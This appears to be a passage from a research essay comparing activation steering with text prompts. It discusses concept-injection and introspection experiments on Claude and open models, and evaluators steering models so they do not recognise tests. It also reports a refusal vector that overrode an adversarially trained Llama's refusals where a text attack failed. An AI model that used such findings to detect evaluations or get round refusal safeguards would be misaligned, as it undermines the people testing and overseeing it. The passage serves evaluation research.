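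Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that text might alter the record too, because it shows that an instruction can put a concept into the activations without putting it into the reply. Lindsey told Claude to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums. The activations on the copied words moved towards the vector for "aquariums", though the sentence did not mention aquariums. They moved less when Lindsey told Claude not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the aquarium component was gone by the last layer, so it had little effect on the output.

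An obvious next experiment is to tell Claude to think about bread while reading the sentence, force the word "bread", and ask whether Claude intended it. Lindsey did not combine the instruction with the forced word. If Claude accepted the word, text would have matched the vector's effect on the answer, but the instruction would also have given Claude a reason to accept it. A stricter comparison would use text that makes bread prominent without giving any reason to say it. The injection is distinctive because it leads Claude to accept a word that nothing in the conversation explains.

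### Whether a model notices the edit

Steering would lose part of its advantage over text if models could notice it and discount it. In his main experiment, Lindsey told Claude that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one.

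Several checks make it unlikely that the vectors simply made Claude more likely to say yes. They did not increase affirmative answers to unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no". Claude also still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it name any concept if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not claiming detection just as a way to mention the concept. Random vectors had to be much longer to produce any detections, and even then Claude detected only 9 in 100.

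Detecting an edit and identifying its content may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found detection in open models, again with no false alarms. The models did not have this ability before they were trained as assistants. Removing their refusal directions improved detection by about 50%, and a trained steering vector improved it by about 75%, so the default rates understate what the models can detect.

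These results matter for evaluators who steer a model to stop it from recognizing a test. Only someone with access to a model's internals can edit its activations, so a model that noticed the edit would have a new reason to suspect a test. Models seem to notice such edits uncommonly unless the prompt explains that they are possible. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. The evaluation experiments did not measure how often the steered models noticed the steering.

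### A model that resisted the text but not the vector

The largest measured gap in favour of steering is in refusal of harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues compared a refusal vector with one simple text-based attack on seven models. On six of them, the attack raised the non-refusal rate for harmful requests to between 77% and nearly 100%, while steering raised it to between 98% and 100%. The two methods differed by at most about 6 percentage points on five of those six models.

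The seventh was a version of Llama-3-8B with extra adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to manipulate. It refused all 572 requests with and without the text attack, but steering got past its refusals on 91% of them, a difference too large to be chance. But the researchers scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, so incoherent text could have counted as a success. More importantly, they tried only one text attack, of a kind that the training apparently blocked.

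How much a failed search shows depends on how many prompts it covered and where they came from. If n prompts drawn at random from some source all fail, then with 95% confidence the share of prompts from that source that would succeed is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With one failed prompt, this limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. With 10 it is 26%, and with 300 it is 1%. The limit applies only to the source those prompts came from. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, 300 rewordings of "you are deployed" might all have failed, and the search would still have missed the sentence that worked. A convincing search would therefore include statements, examples, changes to the situation the prompt describes, and an automatic optimiser that looks for rare successes. The prompts should be tuned as much as the vector is.

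Steering experiments need neutral and reversed vectors to show how much of the effect is disruption. To tell whether steering changed the attribute or only what the model says, an experimenter can also measure the model's actions, such as whether it deletes the files. For the adversarially trained Llama, that would mean checking whether the steered replies carry out the requests, not just whether they contain a refusal.
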